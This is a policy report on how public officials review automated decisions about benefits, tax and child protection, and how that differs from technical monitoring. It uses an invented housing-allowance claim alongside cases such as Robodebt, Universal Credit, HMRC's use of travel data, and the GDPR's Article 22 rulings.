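# Human supervision of automated decisions in public administration: how reviewing a decision differs from monitoring a system

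## Officers, systems and decisions: the background

Human supervision of automated decisions means keeping a public official answerable for a decision about a person when software has done part or all of the work. Governments use such software for benefit claims, visa applications, reports of child neglect, tax returns, policing and job placement. Some programs only sort incoming cases, while others write and send the final letter. Public bodies commonly promise that an official supervises the result, but the value of that promise depends on what the official can see, understand and change, and on how the organisation arranges the work.

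### One claim, from application to letter

In an invented example, Ana Duarte earns 900 euros a month in a school kitchen and applies online for a housing allowance with a monthly income limit of 1,500 euros. Her employer pays on the first of each month, but 1 August falls on a Saturday this year, so that wage reaches her account on 31 July. Her July income therefore includes two wages, totalling 1,800 euros. She explains this in the free-text box on the form.

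A system can be used at almost every step from here. One program matches her details against tax and population records and sorts the claim into a queue. Another scores how likely the claim is to contain an error. A language model condenses her form and bank statements into half a page. A calculation compares 1,800 with 1,500 and recommends refusal, and a template turns the recommendation into a draft letter. Then an officer signs the letter, or the system sends it overnight. *Automated decision making* (2025), the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's guidance for people who instruct Australia's legislative drafters, counts similar uses as automation: making a decision, recommending one, commenting on law or policy for the decision-maker, producing a summary or preliminary assessment, and doing parts of the fact-finding, such as data matching.

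The point at which the officer gets involved varies just as much. An officer may type in the facts before the calculation runs, read the recommendation before the letter goes out, or open the file for the first time when Duarte objects.

In this report, an *officer* is the public official who receives a system's output on a case and is answerable for the decision about the person. An *output* is whatever the system produces on that case, whether a score, a category, a summary, a recommendation, a draft or a finished decision. A *decision* is the act of a public body that changes a person's legal position or treatment, here the refusal of the allowance. In *decision support*, the output informs an officer, who formally decides. An *automated decision* takes effect without an officer's meaningful involvement, and the law has its own tests for what counts as meaningful. *Review* is an officer's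 judgement on whether the output in one case is right in fact, in law and for that person. *Technical monitoring* tracks a system's behaviour over many cases, so its figures can look normal on the day Duarte is wrongly refused the allowance. It covers availability, accuracy, differences between groups, and drift, which is a change in performance over time because the cases or the data have changed.

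### What can go wrong in each type of system

Public bodies tend to call all of this software "AI", which hides differences that matter to the people who check it. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) separates five types by what each allows officials and citizens to do. For an officer faced with an output, the broadest division is between fixed rules, statistical models and language models.

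In a fixed-rule system, people write the rules directly into code. The same facts always give the same result, and a specialist can trace how. Mistakes occur when programmers translate the law wrongly, or when a rule that suits ordinary cases gives the wrong result in an unusual one. Duarte's two wages have a real counterpart in Universal Credit, the British benefit for people on low incomes. *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* (Sales, 2025), a lecture by a justice of the UK Supreme Court, recounts the litigation. The regulations counted wages by the date of receipt so that software could calculate the monthly award. Claimants whose payday moved because of a weekend or bank holiday therefore had two salaries in one period and lost much of that month's benefit. The government defended the rule as a simple way of handling many millions of claimants,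 but the Court of Appeal held it irrational. An officer who checked the arithmetic would have found no mistake, because the fault lay in the regulation. Such faults also recur in every similar case. Australia's Robodebt programme, which recovered supposed overpayments of welfare, wrongly treated people's income as if they earned it evenly over time, and the government later refunded 740 million Australian dollars to more than 381,000 people.

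A statistical model takes its rules from records of past cases. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county uses in child protection, scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of abuse or neglect. It uses logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors to reach a probability, so auditors can read the weights. Even experts cannot usefully inspect the learned logic of deep neural networks and other complex models, so they have to test the model's behaviour from outside. Both kinds of model can carry old inequalities from the records into new scores. Even with better data, a score would describe a group of claims rather than an individual claim. Suppose that 30 of every 100 claims with Duarte's score prove to contain an error. The score is then accurate, but 70 of those 100 claimants have given correct information, and the officer cannot tell from the score which group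 Duarte belongs to.

Language models, trained on very large amounts of text, can summarise, draft and answer questions on almost any subject. An outside company usually trains them, and the public body may never test them properly on its own work. New York City's MyCity chatbot, meant to guide business owners through local rules, wrongly told them that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. Fluent prose makes such errors hard to notice, and as Rystrøm and colleagues point out, a model's explanation of its own output may not match what produced it. Omissions are even harder to notice. If the half-page summary of Duarte's claim leaves out the line about her payday, the officer has no reason to look for it.

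In 2024 the British Home Office piloted a language model that summarises asylum interviews, and estimated that it saved 23 minutes per case. Specialists checked every summary before officers used it and withdrew 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. The pilot therefore did not show whether officers would have caught these faulty summaries themselves. Of the officers who used the remaining summaries, 23% were not fully confident in them. In a later answer, the minister described the tool as an aid to casework that cannot be used to decide a claim (Norris, 2026, in *Asylum*). That makes it decision support by definition, though a summary may still determine the outcome of a claim if the officer reads nothing else.

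Newer systems, known as agents, use language models to carry out a series of steps, such as querying several registers and acting on the answers. Estonia is rebuilding its public-service chatbot, Bürokratt, to work this way. An agent may not produce a single output that staff can check before its actions have consequences, so staff have to be able to intervene while it runs.

### What makes a decision more than a prediction

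Even if a model could predict almost perfectly which claimants meet the conditions for the allowance, a public body that acted on the prediction alone would still skip most of what the law requires of a decision.

A statute gives a minister, an agency or the holder of a particular office the power to grant or refuse. That decision-maker, or somebody acting for them, has to find the facts of the individual case, which for Duarte means what she earned and when, and weigh the relevant circumstances where the statute leaves room for judgement. In common-law countries, an official who has such a discretion may not replace it with a rigid rule of the agency's own making. The person affected can usually expect reasons and can challenge the outcome. An English court hearing a challenge asks, as Sales explains, whether the process was fair and whether the decision fell within the legal limits of the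 power and the range of reasonable responses. It does not generally ask whether it would have decided the same way.

Accuracy is only one purpose of these requirements. Sales cites a Supreme Court judgment on parole hearings, according to which fair procedure respects people as responsible agents who should have a chance to take part in decisions about them. Duarte takes part through the free-text box. If nobody reads it, she has had no part in the decision, even if the refusal is correct.

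Revenue NSW, the revenue office of the Australian state of New South Wales, used an automated process to issue garnishee orders, which take money from a debtor's bank account. The state Ombudsman obtained legal advice that the process was unlawful between early 2016 and March 2019, according to iTnews' *Revenue NSW unlawfully collected debts using automated system*. The statute required someone to be satisfied that an order was justified, and counsel found that no authorised person had reached that conclusion through "a mental process of reasoning". Counsel also thought that the manual step the agency added in March 2019 was insufficient. This was a lawyer's opinion, and no court had ruled on it. The defect counsel described would exist even if the debts were real, because no authorised person had decided that the orders were justified.

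### Discretion, and where it went

Discretion is the room that the law, or the nature of the work, leaves an official to choose between outcomes. The classic account is Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), a study of American police officers, teachers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public. Lipsky argued that these staff make policy, because their choices in single cases add up to what the agency does. More rules do not necessarily reduce discretion. Welfare regulations were so long, and changed so often, that staff could follow only the most basic of them consistently. Discretion also persists because many situations are too complicated to script in advance, and because the public wants compassion and flexibility from its agencies as well as impartiality. Staff can also use discretion to discriminate. In 1968 the Boston Housing Authority adopted a rule meant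 to integrate its housing projects by offering applicants places only in the three with the highest vacancy rates. Staff who wanted to keep favouring elderly poor white applicants told them how to get their applications treated as emergencies, and processed other applicants routinely.

Computers moved much of this discretion from front-line officials to the people who design the systems. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces this change in the Dutch student-grant office, where officials had once known many applicants personally and set amounts case by case. The first computers, in the mid-1960s, stored data and printed decisions. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officials could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. In practice they pressed a button to accept. After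 a new law in 1986, staff typed in forms, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected. System designers and legal staff now made choices for every student at once when they turned vague statutory terms into code. An administrative court rejected the way they had coded the rules on travel expenses. Bovens and Zouridis confined their argument to large agencies that handle thousands of routine cases under detailed law, and left open whether it applies to policing, teaching and nursing. Even in those large agencies, front-line staff kept some leeway, partly through the way they entered the facts, according to later research reported in *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020).

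### Why governments automate

The most obvious reason agencies automate decisions is volume. The Dutch tax administration receives about 11 million returns a year. Zouridis and colleagues estimate that the computer settles about 90% of them, while fraud-risk rules select the rest for officials. For Dutch child benefit, the computer's share was 77% in 2014. Reading every file would take far more staff than any treasury is likely to pay for. Agencies also automate to cut costs, since minutes saved on each asylum interview or benefit claim add up quickly across a national caseload.

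Consistency is a different kind of reason for automating decisions, because it concerns fairness between claimants. As Sales observes, an officer in a large benefits or immigration system cannot compare each case with all the earlier ones, but software can apply one rule to all of them. Unaided officers also bring their own prejudices. In the old Dutch grant office, officials gave women students less money than men because, they reasoned, women could sew their own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that anyone with a car could pay for their own education. Bovens and Zouridis cite research finding that the legal quality of decisions in comparable agencies rose markedly once expert systems fully supported decision-making.

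*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites evidence that algorithms can make policy-relevant predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. It also lists tools in criminal justice, education, policing and welfare with notably high error rates, so a given tool may not do better than the officers it assists or replaces. Consistency also has a drawback even when the software works as intended, because it can rule out exceptions for individual circumstances. Before 1990, a Dutch prosecutor could reduce a speeding fine if the driver showed convincingly that a traffic sign had been missing. The law no longer allowed this under the automated scheme that followed. Green describes policies that require human oversight as an attempt to combine the software's consistency with an officer's judgement of the individual case.

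### How widely governments use these systems

Almost all richer countries now use AI in government, at least by a loose measure. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) found that 35 of the 36 member countries with data used it in at least one area of government. The number using it in public services rose from 22 of 33 countries in the 2023 survey to 27 of 36 in the 2025 survey. About 64% of countries used generative AI, which includes language models, for at least one purpose, and 15 of the 36 used it to produce reports or summaries that inform decision-making. Germany and the United States did not take part. The latest answers cover 2023 and 2024, so present use is probably wider.

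These are counts of countries, and a single chatbot is enough to include a country, so they don't show how many decisions about people depend on a system's output. Older fixed-rule programs may not be counted, because many administrations would not call them AI. *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI across functions of government*, an earlier OECD review of 200 uses, does include rule-based systems, describing them as the long-standing part of the field and generative AI as still limited. Of the 36 countries, 11 audit systems after putting them into service, and only 6 keep an open register of the algorithms their governments use. In most of the others, a claimant like Duarte has no public list where she can check whether a system handled her claim.

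## Separating the review of decisions from the monitoring of the system

Somebody has to open Duarte's file to find out whether she should have had her allowance, but finding out how often the system makes the same mistake requires looking across the whole caseload. Both tasks are called human oversight, so a public body can do one of them well and believe it has done the other.

### The two jobs compared

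| | Review of a decision | Technical monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| What staff examine | One output, together with the person's file | Outputs, incoming data and service across many cases |
| Standard of correctness | Right in fact, in law and for this person | Performance against a specification and agreed thresholds |
| Evidence | Documents, the person's own account, the legal rule | Logs, error rates overall and by group, cases with known right answers |
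| Who is competent | An officer who knows the law and has the power to decide | Analysts and engineers who know the system and its data |
| When it happens | Before the decision takes effect, or after an objection | Continuously or at intervals, mostly after decisions have gone out |
| Remedy for a fault | Depart from the output in this case | Correct, retrain or pause the system for all cases |

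The standard of correctness probably causes the most confusion. An analyst monitoring the system counts an output as correct when it matches the specification or a set of already checked answers, while an officer reviewing a decision has to ask what the law gives this claimant on these facts. The two standards usually agree, but they differ when the specification misstates the law or the data leave out something that matters, such as why a claimant has two wages in July.

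Logs show how many claims the system refused, but analysts can tell how many it refused wrongly only if they know the right answers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US standards institute NIST, reports that such answers often arrive late, cost a great deal or do not exist. In benefits work, the nearest thing to a right answer is often an officer's careful decision, so monitoring depends partly on review. If officers accept the system's decisions without checking them, even a 98% agreement rate is not evidence that the system is accurate.

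Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six kinds, covering the system's functions, its infrastructure, how people interact with it, its security, its compliance with rules, and its large-scale effects. An officer who reviews individual decisions sees very little of this. An engineer who can explain every line of the code may not know which payments count as income under the statute, and has no legal power to grant an allowance.

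These different powers also limit what each can do about a fault. An officer can award Duarte the allowance today, but the system will count wages the same way next month. Engineers can change how it counts wages for everyone, though usually after many letters have gone out. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats the period before an output takes effect as the most consequential time for a person to step in, because they can still prevent the harm.

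### A system that is right 98% of the time

Suppose Duarte's agency receives 50,000 claims a month. The system gets 98% of them right, and an alarm sounds if that figure drops below 97%. The 1,000 errors are very unevenly distributed.

| Claimants | Claims | Wrong outputs | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| With irregular earnings | 2,000 | 800 | 40% |
| Everyone else | 48,000 | 200 | about 0.4% |
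| All | 50,000 | 1,000 | 2% |

The dashboard correctly shows 98% and no alarm. The alarm goes off only if there are more than 1,500 errors in a month. If the error rate for everyone else stayed the same, the system could decide wrongly for 1,300 of the 2,000 claimants with irregular earnings, or 65%, without setting off the alarm.

Suppose that 250 officers share the claims, 200 each. The officer who opens Duarte's file sees two wages in July, a note about the payday and a recommendation to refuse, and can work out that the refusal would be wrong. In the same month, this officer sees about eight claimants with irregular earnings. The system gets roughly three of them wrong, so the error looks occasional. The officer does not know that the other 249 officers are correcting the same error, or perhaps letting it through.

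Neither the officer nor the analyst, working alone, can see that the system fails two in five claimants with irregular pay. The officer doesn't have the totals. The analyst might sort the errors by age, district and language and find no pattern, because the agency may have no data field for irregular pay. If the officer writes down what was odd about the file, the analyst can look for every claim like it.

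It would help if the system automatically referred such claims to an officer, but EDPS warns against assuming that it will. Many systems cannot reliably assess the limits of their own capabilities, and even one that registers high uncertainty may continue unless its designers have built in a way to hand the case to an officer. The briefing suggests that a welfare system should alert an officer when income records conflict with the income a person has declared, which closely fits Duarte's claim.

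Something similar to the invented example happened in Britain in 2025, when HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, which also pays Child Benefit, used airline travel data to look for claimants who had moved abroad. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how staff in a 2024 pilot first checked payroll records for signs that the claimant still worked in the UK. This check removed 12% of the matches before HMRC contacted anyone. For the wider rollout, HMRC moved the check to the end of the process, largely because it had to rely on temporary staff and thought the check was too complicated for them. It opened 23,794 enquiries and immediately suspended payment in each one.

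In the travel data, people who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through the Republic looked as if they had never returned. According to The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit*, the programme mistakenly targeted hundreds of households in Northern Ireland. Across the rollout, HMRC confirmed that 38% of the matches it investigated were ineligible, compared with 54% in the pilot. The comparison is rough, and HMRC attributes the difference to its later decision to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone. Its performance figures mostly measured compliance outcomes, and the problems came to light when claimants telephoned and the press reported their stories. The payroll check had been a small piece of case review, supplying a fact about each claimant that the travel data could not.

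### A rule applied exactly as specified

Technical monitoring cannot detect that a system is acting unlawfully if the system makes no technical error. If the specification contains an unlawful rule, as it did in Robodebt, a program that follows the rule will pass every test that compares its outputs with the specification.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) investigated a later Australian case, in which the government cancelled the income support of job seekers who had repeatedly missed appointments or other obligations. Before April 2022, a decision-maker who found no reasonable excuse had to reduce or cancel the payment. Parliament then replaced "must" with "may", so somebody now had to consider whether the penalty suited the person's circumstances. The agencies did not change the software, so once an official recorded that there was no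 reasonable excuse, the system cancelled the payment without anyone considering those circumstances. It cancelled 964 people's payments this way before the employment department, DEWR, paused these cancellations in July 2024.

DEWR tested whether the code and workflows matched its business rules, but the Ombudsman could not establish that it tested the system against the law. The department's staff found coding errors, including two that kept job seekers in the penalty stage for too long and affected 1,165 people. Services Australia, which pays the benefits, had a quality system for checking whether individual decisions had support in legislation, but the Ombudsman thought it would probably have missed the legal fault too, since both agencies assumed that the automatic step was lawful. Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising on something else.

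Case review therefore adds a legal check only if somebody compares the output with the law itself, rather than with the agency's summary of it. The UK government now accepts that its guidance on averaging irregular earnings did not accurately reflect the law between April 2015 and September 2025. It will look again at more than 200,000 cases of Carer's Allowance, a benefit for people who spend at least 35 hours a week caring for someone. An officer who followed that guidance conscientiously could have confirmed a wrong decision.

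Officers can't realistically go back to the statute for every claim, but lawyers can compare the system's rules with the statute before launch and whenever either changes. DEWR eventually separated these questions. Its *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report* lists a legal review of whether decisions follow the legislation and a separate review of the IT system against policy and business rules.

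### Faults that no single file shows

Officers can also miss problems, such as a gradual fall in accuracy, even when they know the law and read every page. Suppose accuracy drops from 98% to 97% over a year because employers change how they report wages. An officer with 200 claims a month now sees six errors instead of four, and would need to keep a careful tally to notice the change. Across the agency, the same decline produces another 500 wrong outputs every month.

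Differences between groups can be harder still to notice, because each decision may be defensible on its own. The system might ask for extra payslips from 30% of claimants born abroad and from 10% of other claimants with similar claims. An officer who saw one of these requests would find nothing wrong with it, since payslips are sensible evidence of income. Someone would have to count the requests and compare the groups to notice the unequal treatment. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) likewise uses group fairness as an example of something that overseers monitor across many decisions rather than in individual ones. Rao and colleagues raise the related problem of harm that is spread over thousands of people and may not be observable in any one case.

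Monitoring will catch these faults only if analysts have baseline figures from before the change and have agreed how large a deviation should trigger a response. Rao and colleagues list both among the current gaps in practice. The 97% threshold in the worked example provides such a trigger for the caseload as a whole, but it does not protect irregular earners, because they make up only 4% of the claims.

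### What a person can check in real time

A manager cannot close these gaps by asking officers to confirm, before they sign, that the system has worked properly on each case. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about the operators who supervise automated industrial plants, explains why.

Bainbridge argued that if engineers can specify a decision fully, a computer can make it faster than a person, take more factors into account and apply the criteria more exactly. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge in general terms whether its decisions are "acceptable". But if the company brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should prevail when the two disagree. Bainbridge called the operator's task impossible.

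The argument needs some adjustment for a benefits office. Duarte's officer does not have to keep pace with a chemical process, and can check the sum of two wages on paper. But the officer cannot repeat the matching against tax and population records, or recalculate a score that combines dozens of factors, so people running test software have to establish whether the program followed its rules.

The officer has one advantage over the plant operator, because the law sets a standard for an acceptable decision independently of the computer, and the file may hold evidence the computer did not use, such as Duarte's note about her payday. An officer who has only a risk score loses this advantage and faces much the same impossible task as Bainbridge's operator.

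Bainbridge also cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Automatic alarms are therefore needed to detect such events, and Bainbridge asked who would notice if the alarm system was not working properly. In the 50,000-claim example, the alarm works, but its designers set it to track the wrong figure. The officers who keep finding wrong refusals are the most likely to notice this.

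### Three layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues propose that organisations divide oversight into at least three layers. In the real-time layer, people stop, change or override individual outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. In the systemic layer, people look across many cases and retrain or redesign the system, or change the staffing and procedures around it. In the compliance layer, people enforce legal and contractual duties. For example, a hospital compliance officer might use patients' reports to order the retraining of a model.

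At Duarte's agency, the officer would belong to the real-time layer, the analysts to the systemic layer, and lawyers and internal auditors to the compliance layer. One person can hold more than one of these roles. For example, the radiologist who corrects a report can also tell the developers that the same mistake keeps appearing.

A separate compliance layer is useful because the people in the other two can share a mistaken belief about the law. In the Australian case, DEWR's policy staff thought that its lawyers understood how the automated process worked, while the lawyers thought that the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. Gaube and colleagues found a similar risk when they applied their framework to a hiring system and wrote down who was responsible for what. They saw that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other.

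The framework also helps explain why a layer fails. Overseers need to have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They then need the capacity to act and a feasible action to take. In the worked example, the analysts fail at the first step because their data do not identify irregular earners. The officer has the information for one case and interprets it correctly, but cannot change the rule.

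The framework came out of a 2025 research seminar. Its creators applied it to air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, as well as hiring. These exercises helped clarify responsibilities, but they did not measure whether layered oversight reduces harm.

### Passing warnings between officers and technical staff

Decision review and system monitoring need a channel between them, and in many offices the obvious candidate is the complaints procedure. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines how that channel could fail in a Dutch city where caseworkers use a rule-based tool called Avola to assess welfare claims. The city sends each complaint to the caseworker responsible. It did not track error measures for the tool, and in its own rights assessment it called errors "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them.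 If staff settle complaints one by one and nobody adds them up, a recurring fault never leads to a change request, and the developers never correct it. De Troya and colleagues identified this scenario through a safety analysis, using documents, interviews and workshops with eight participants, and did not observe it happening.

A better channel starts with the form, where Duarte's officer can give a short reason for departing from the recommendation, such as "two paydays in one month". A named member of staff reads the reasons from all 250 officers. If only one officer in ten reports the problem once in a month, that person will see 25 notes describing the same pattern.

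An analyst can use that description to search for every claim with irregular wages, then draw a few at random. Experienced officers decide these claims afresh, without seeing the system's output. The draw has to be random because officers already believed the files they reported were wrong. A large fault shows up in a very small sample. Ten random files from this group would contain four errors on average. If the group's true error rate were the overall 2%, four or more errors would occur in ten files only about three times in 100,000. Ten files are therefore enough to justify holding similar refusals while the analyst checks more of them.

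Engineers can fix a coding error, but a doubt about the rule itself has to go to lawyers, since engineers can only confirm that the program follows its specification. In April 2021, a year before the Australian amendment took effect, Services Australia rightly asked DEWR about the removal of "must" and said that it was critically important to meet. DEWR replied that it did not intend the change to alter existing processes, without checking the system against the new wording. The Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia raised the matter again.

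Technical staff also have to pass warnings on to officers, who may never look at a dashboard. Suppose the monthly feed of wages from the tax register fails on 3 September. Officers need to know which claims this affects, what to look for in the file and whether to hold any letters. A useful message would include instructions to ask for payslips on claims received since that date and to send no refusal based only on the register. One participant in the workshops run by Rao and colleagues found it unclear what the plan was once monitoring had detected an anomaly.

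Someone must also have the authority to pause the system and be willing to use it. HMRC changed its process within two to four weeks of the first signs of trouble, and stopped opening new enquiries at the end of October 2025. DEWR paused cancellations almost ten months after the lawyers' warning and several months after receiving draft legal advice. When HMRC resumed opening enquiries in March 2026, it initially capped new cases at 50 a week, checked the quality of the work and telephoned claimants to follow up. This combined monitoring with attention to individual cases while the numbers were small.

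### When monitoring is enough

An agency with error rates for every relevant group, prompt alarms and a working channel might reasonably ask why it should still pay officers to read files. Green argues that people cannot perform the oversight that government policies expect of them, and favours a shift towards oversight by institutions. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) suggest varying human involvement with risk. People would monitor low-risk systems and step in when something unusual happened, but would take part in individual decisions where the risk was medium or high. They illustrate this proposal with examples but offer no evidence on how well the division works in practice.

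The figures in the worked example partly support the objection. Among people with regular earnings, officers would have to read 240 files to find one error, and might introduce errors of their own. Among people with irregular earnings, they would find one in every two and a half files. If officers read only those 2,000 files, 4% of the total, and corrected every error, the share of right decisions would rise from 98% to 99.6%. Officers may not catch the errors in those files, but good monitoring can at least direct them to where errors are most likely.

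Monitoring alone can be enough where the rule requires no judgment and the facts come from undisputed records. Mistakes should also be small and easy to reverse, and the correct decisions should become known soon enough for analysts to measure accuracy. The yearly increase in a benefit meets these conditions. A tax return that matches the employer's figures, or the grant of an allowance to somebody who plainly qualifies, more or less meets them too.

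The objection is much weaker for refusals, cancellations and penalties. If a statute requires somebody to consider a person's circumstances, as in the Australian case, no accuracy rate can replace that consideration. When a claimant disputes the facts, the agency cannot settle the dispute by citing the records that the claimant says are wrong. Refusals also tend to produce poor monitoring data, because some people who are wrongly refused never object, and the agency may then count their cases as correct.

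## Deciding which outputs an officer must review, and what the law requires

Duarte's agency produces many outputs besides refusals, including queue positions, error scores, summaries and grants. If officers reviewed all of them with equal care, they would have little time left for the refusals. For each kind of output, the agency has to decide whether an officer must judge every case before the output takes effect, only the cases that people dispute, or none. Legal tests settle only some of these choices, and they are easier to apply once the agency knows how each output affects people.

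### Four questions to ask about each output

1. Does the output change someone's legal position or treatment?
2. Does the rule leave room for judgement?
3. Can the agency undo the harm if the output is wrong?
4. Can an officer add information that the system lacks?

An output that changes nothing for anyone needs monitoring but no case review. If an output does affect someone and the rule calls for judgement, an officer has to decide every case, however accurate the system is. If the rule leaves no room for judgement, an officer should review an output before it takes effect when it could do lasting damage, and can otherwise wait until somebody objects. An officer who sees only what the system saw can do little more than repeat its work, so the agency must provide a way to find out more, such as a call to the claimant, or stop using the system for that decision.

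It can be hard to tell whether an output changes someone's treatment. Selecting a tax return for a manual check, for example, does not alter what the taxpayer owes. In *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), its advice to the minister responsible for tax, the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) says a light, expected check is normally too slight to count, even if it takes the taxpayer some effort. The authority is stricter about effects that last, recur or carry over into other settings, such as when an agency automatically stores a risk label and shares it. HMRC's travel-data matches had an immediate effect because HMRC suspended Child Benefit as soon as it opened an enquiry.

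One word can determine whether a rule leaves room for judgement, as it did when Australia's parliament replaced "must" with "may". Terms such as "reasonable" or "hardship" are also signs that a rule leaves such room, as are facts that people can legitimately interpret differently, such as whether two people live together as a couple.

### A parking fine, a benefit refusal and a child-protection referral

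| | Parking fine from a camera | Refusal of a housing allowance | Score on a report of child neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes legal position or treatment? | Yes, the driver owes money | Yes, the claimant gets nothing | Yes, if it settles whether anyone contacts the family |
| Room for judgement? | Little | Some, for example over what counts as July's income | A great deal |
| Can the agency undo the harm? | Mostly, with a refund | Partly, since back payment does not restore a lost home | Often not |
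| Can an officer add information? | A little, from the photograph | Yes, from payslips and the claimant's note | Yes, from the caller, earlier records and a visit |
| When to review | After an objection, and before enforcement | Every refusal, before the letter goes out | Every report, whatever its score |

Suppose a city issues 100,000 parking fines a year and its cameras misread one number plate in 200, so 500 fines go to the wrong people. An officer who spent a minute comparing each photograph with the recorded plate would need about 1,670 hours, roughly one person's working year. The city might reasonably pay for that, or have the system refer only blurred plates. But the photograph will not show that a disabled passenger's badge had slipped off the dashboard. Review after an objection is more useful in such cases because the driver has to explain what happened. An officer should also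 look at the case before the city adds surcharges or sends bailiffs, because a refund afterwards may not put things right.

The agency could let the system grant the full housing allowance to people who plainly qualify, provided the law permits this, and send every refusal to an officer. An officer should also review reduced awards, because if Duarte is entitled to 200 euros a month and the system awards her 50, it has refused her the other 150.

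The child-protection case shows why an agency should not choose cases for review by high scores alone. Suppose a hotline receives 1,000 reports a month, and officers read only the 200 with the highest scores while the system closes the other 800 on its own. If 1% of those 800 reports each concern a child in serious danger, nobody investigates the situation of eight children. Similarly, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens points out that a system that marks 1% of applications as risky has also profiled the other 99%, because it has given them a low-risk label. Profiling means using personal data to assess or predict something about a person.

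### Three ways of writing the requirement

Legislators have rarely started from questions like these. Green collected 41 documents on human oversight of government algorithms (laws, bills, guidance and papers on risk-assessment tools) and found three approaches. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven required human input to be "meaningful".

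A restriction on solely automated decisions does not cover systems that only help a person decide. In most high-stakes work at public bodies, including criminal justice and child protection, a person already makes the final decision, so the restriction often does not apply to the systems that worry people most. Twelve of the policies in this group give people a right to human intervention after an automated decision, but this right helps only those who know about it and can pursue it.

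The documents that stress discretion mostly concern American risk scores. Allegheny County, for example, emphasised that its supervisors had full discretion over which calls to investigate. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted risk scores in criminal sentencing because judges could still decide how much weight to give them. This approach protects the officer's formal power to disagree but does not require the officer to examine anything.

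The policies that call for meaningful input try to address that weakness. None defines "meaningful" precisely, but Green finds three recurring elements. The person must be able to disagree with the algorithm, must understand how it works, and must weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on the output. Green doubts that people can reliably do this, but regulators have included these elements in their tests.

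### The GDPR and two rulings on credit scores

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. It applies when there is a decision, the decision is "based solely on automated processing", and it has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Decisions made by fixed-rule software can meet these conditions as easily as those made by a language model.

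Article 22 allows such decisions when a contract makes them necessary, when the person gives explicit consent, or when EU or national law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards. Public bodies mostly rely on authorisation by law. The Netherlands has a general provision that lets them automate decisions not based on profiling. According to the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, this provision is not enough by itself because it leaves the safeguards to each agency. Dutch administrative law can often supply them, but the agency must check beforehand whether it does so for the process it wants to automate. Automatically granting a request needs authorisation too, since the authority reads Article 22 as covering decisions in a person's favour.

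In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA, the EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered when a score counts as a decision. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. But the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, companies could avoid Article 22 by calling the score preparatory.

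If a low score nearly always leads a public body's officers to refuse an application, calling the system "decision support" may not keep it outside Article 22. However, the ruling involved two separate companies, and the CJEU did not set a percentage for "strongly" or consider an officer who studies each file and still agrees with almost every score.

The second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerned explanations. A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month on the basis of an automated credit assessment that she could not afford it. The information she then received from the credit agency suggested that her credit standing was very good. The CJEU held that a person subject to an automated decision can require an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so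 a complex formula or a description of every step is not enough. A court may accept an account of how different data would have changed the result. Duarte's agency could tell her that it would have counted 900 euros for July and granted the allowance if her August wage had arrived on 1 August.

If a company objects that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests. Public bodies that buy scoring tools would therefore benefit from securing access to this information in the contract, in case a claimant asks for it.

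In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions. The new version would list the conditions under which organisations may make such decisions. Authorisation by law would remain one of those conditions, so the proposal would probably change more for companies than for public bodies. It cannot take effect unless the European Parliament and the Council adopt it. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act are separate and did not change Article 22.

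### What the AI Act will require of public bodies

The EU's AI Act regulates systems according to their risk, and Annex III lists the high-risk uses. These include systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, and some uses in policing, migration and recruitment. The list does not name child protection, so a tool for screening reports would have to come under a broader heading to count as high-risk. Software that only carries out rules written by people falls outside the Act's definition of AI. The Act would therefore probably not cover software that compares Duarte's 1,800 euros with the 1,500-euro limit, but it would cover a system that has learned from data to score the risk of error in her claim.

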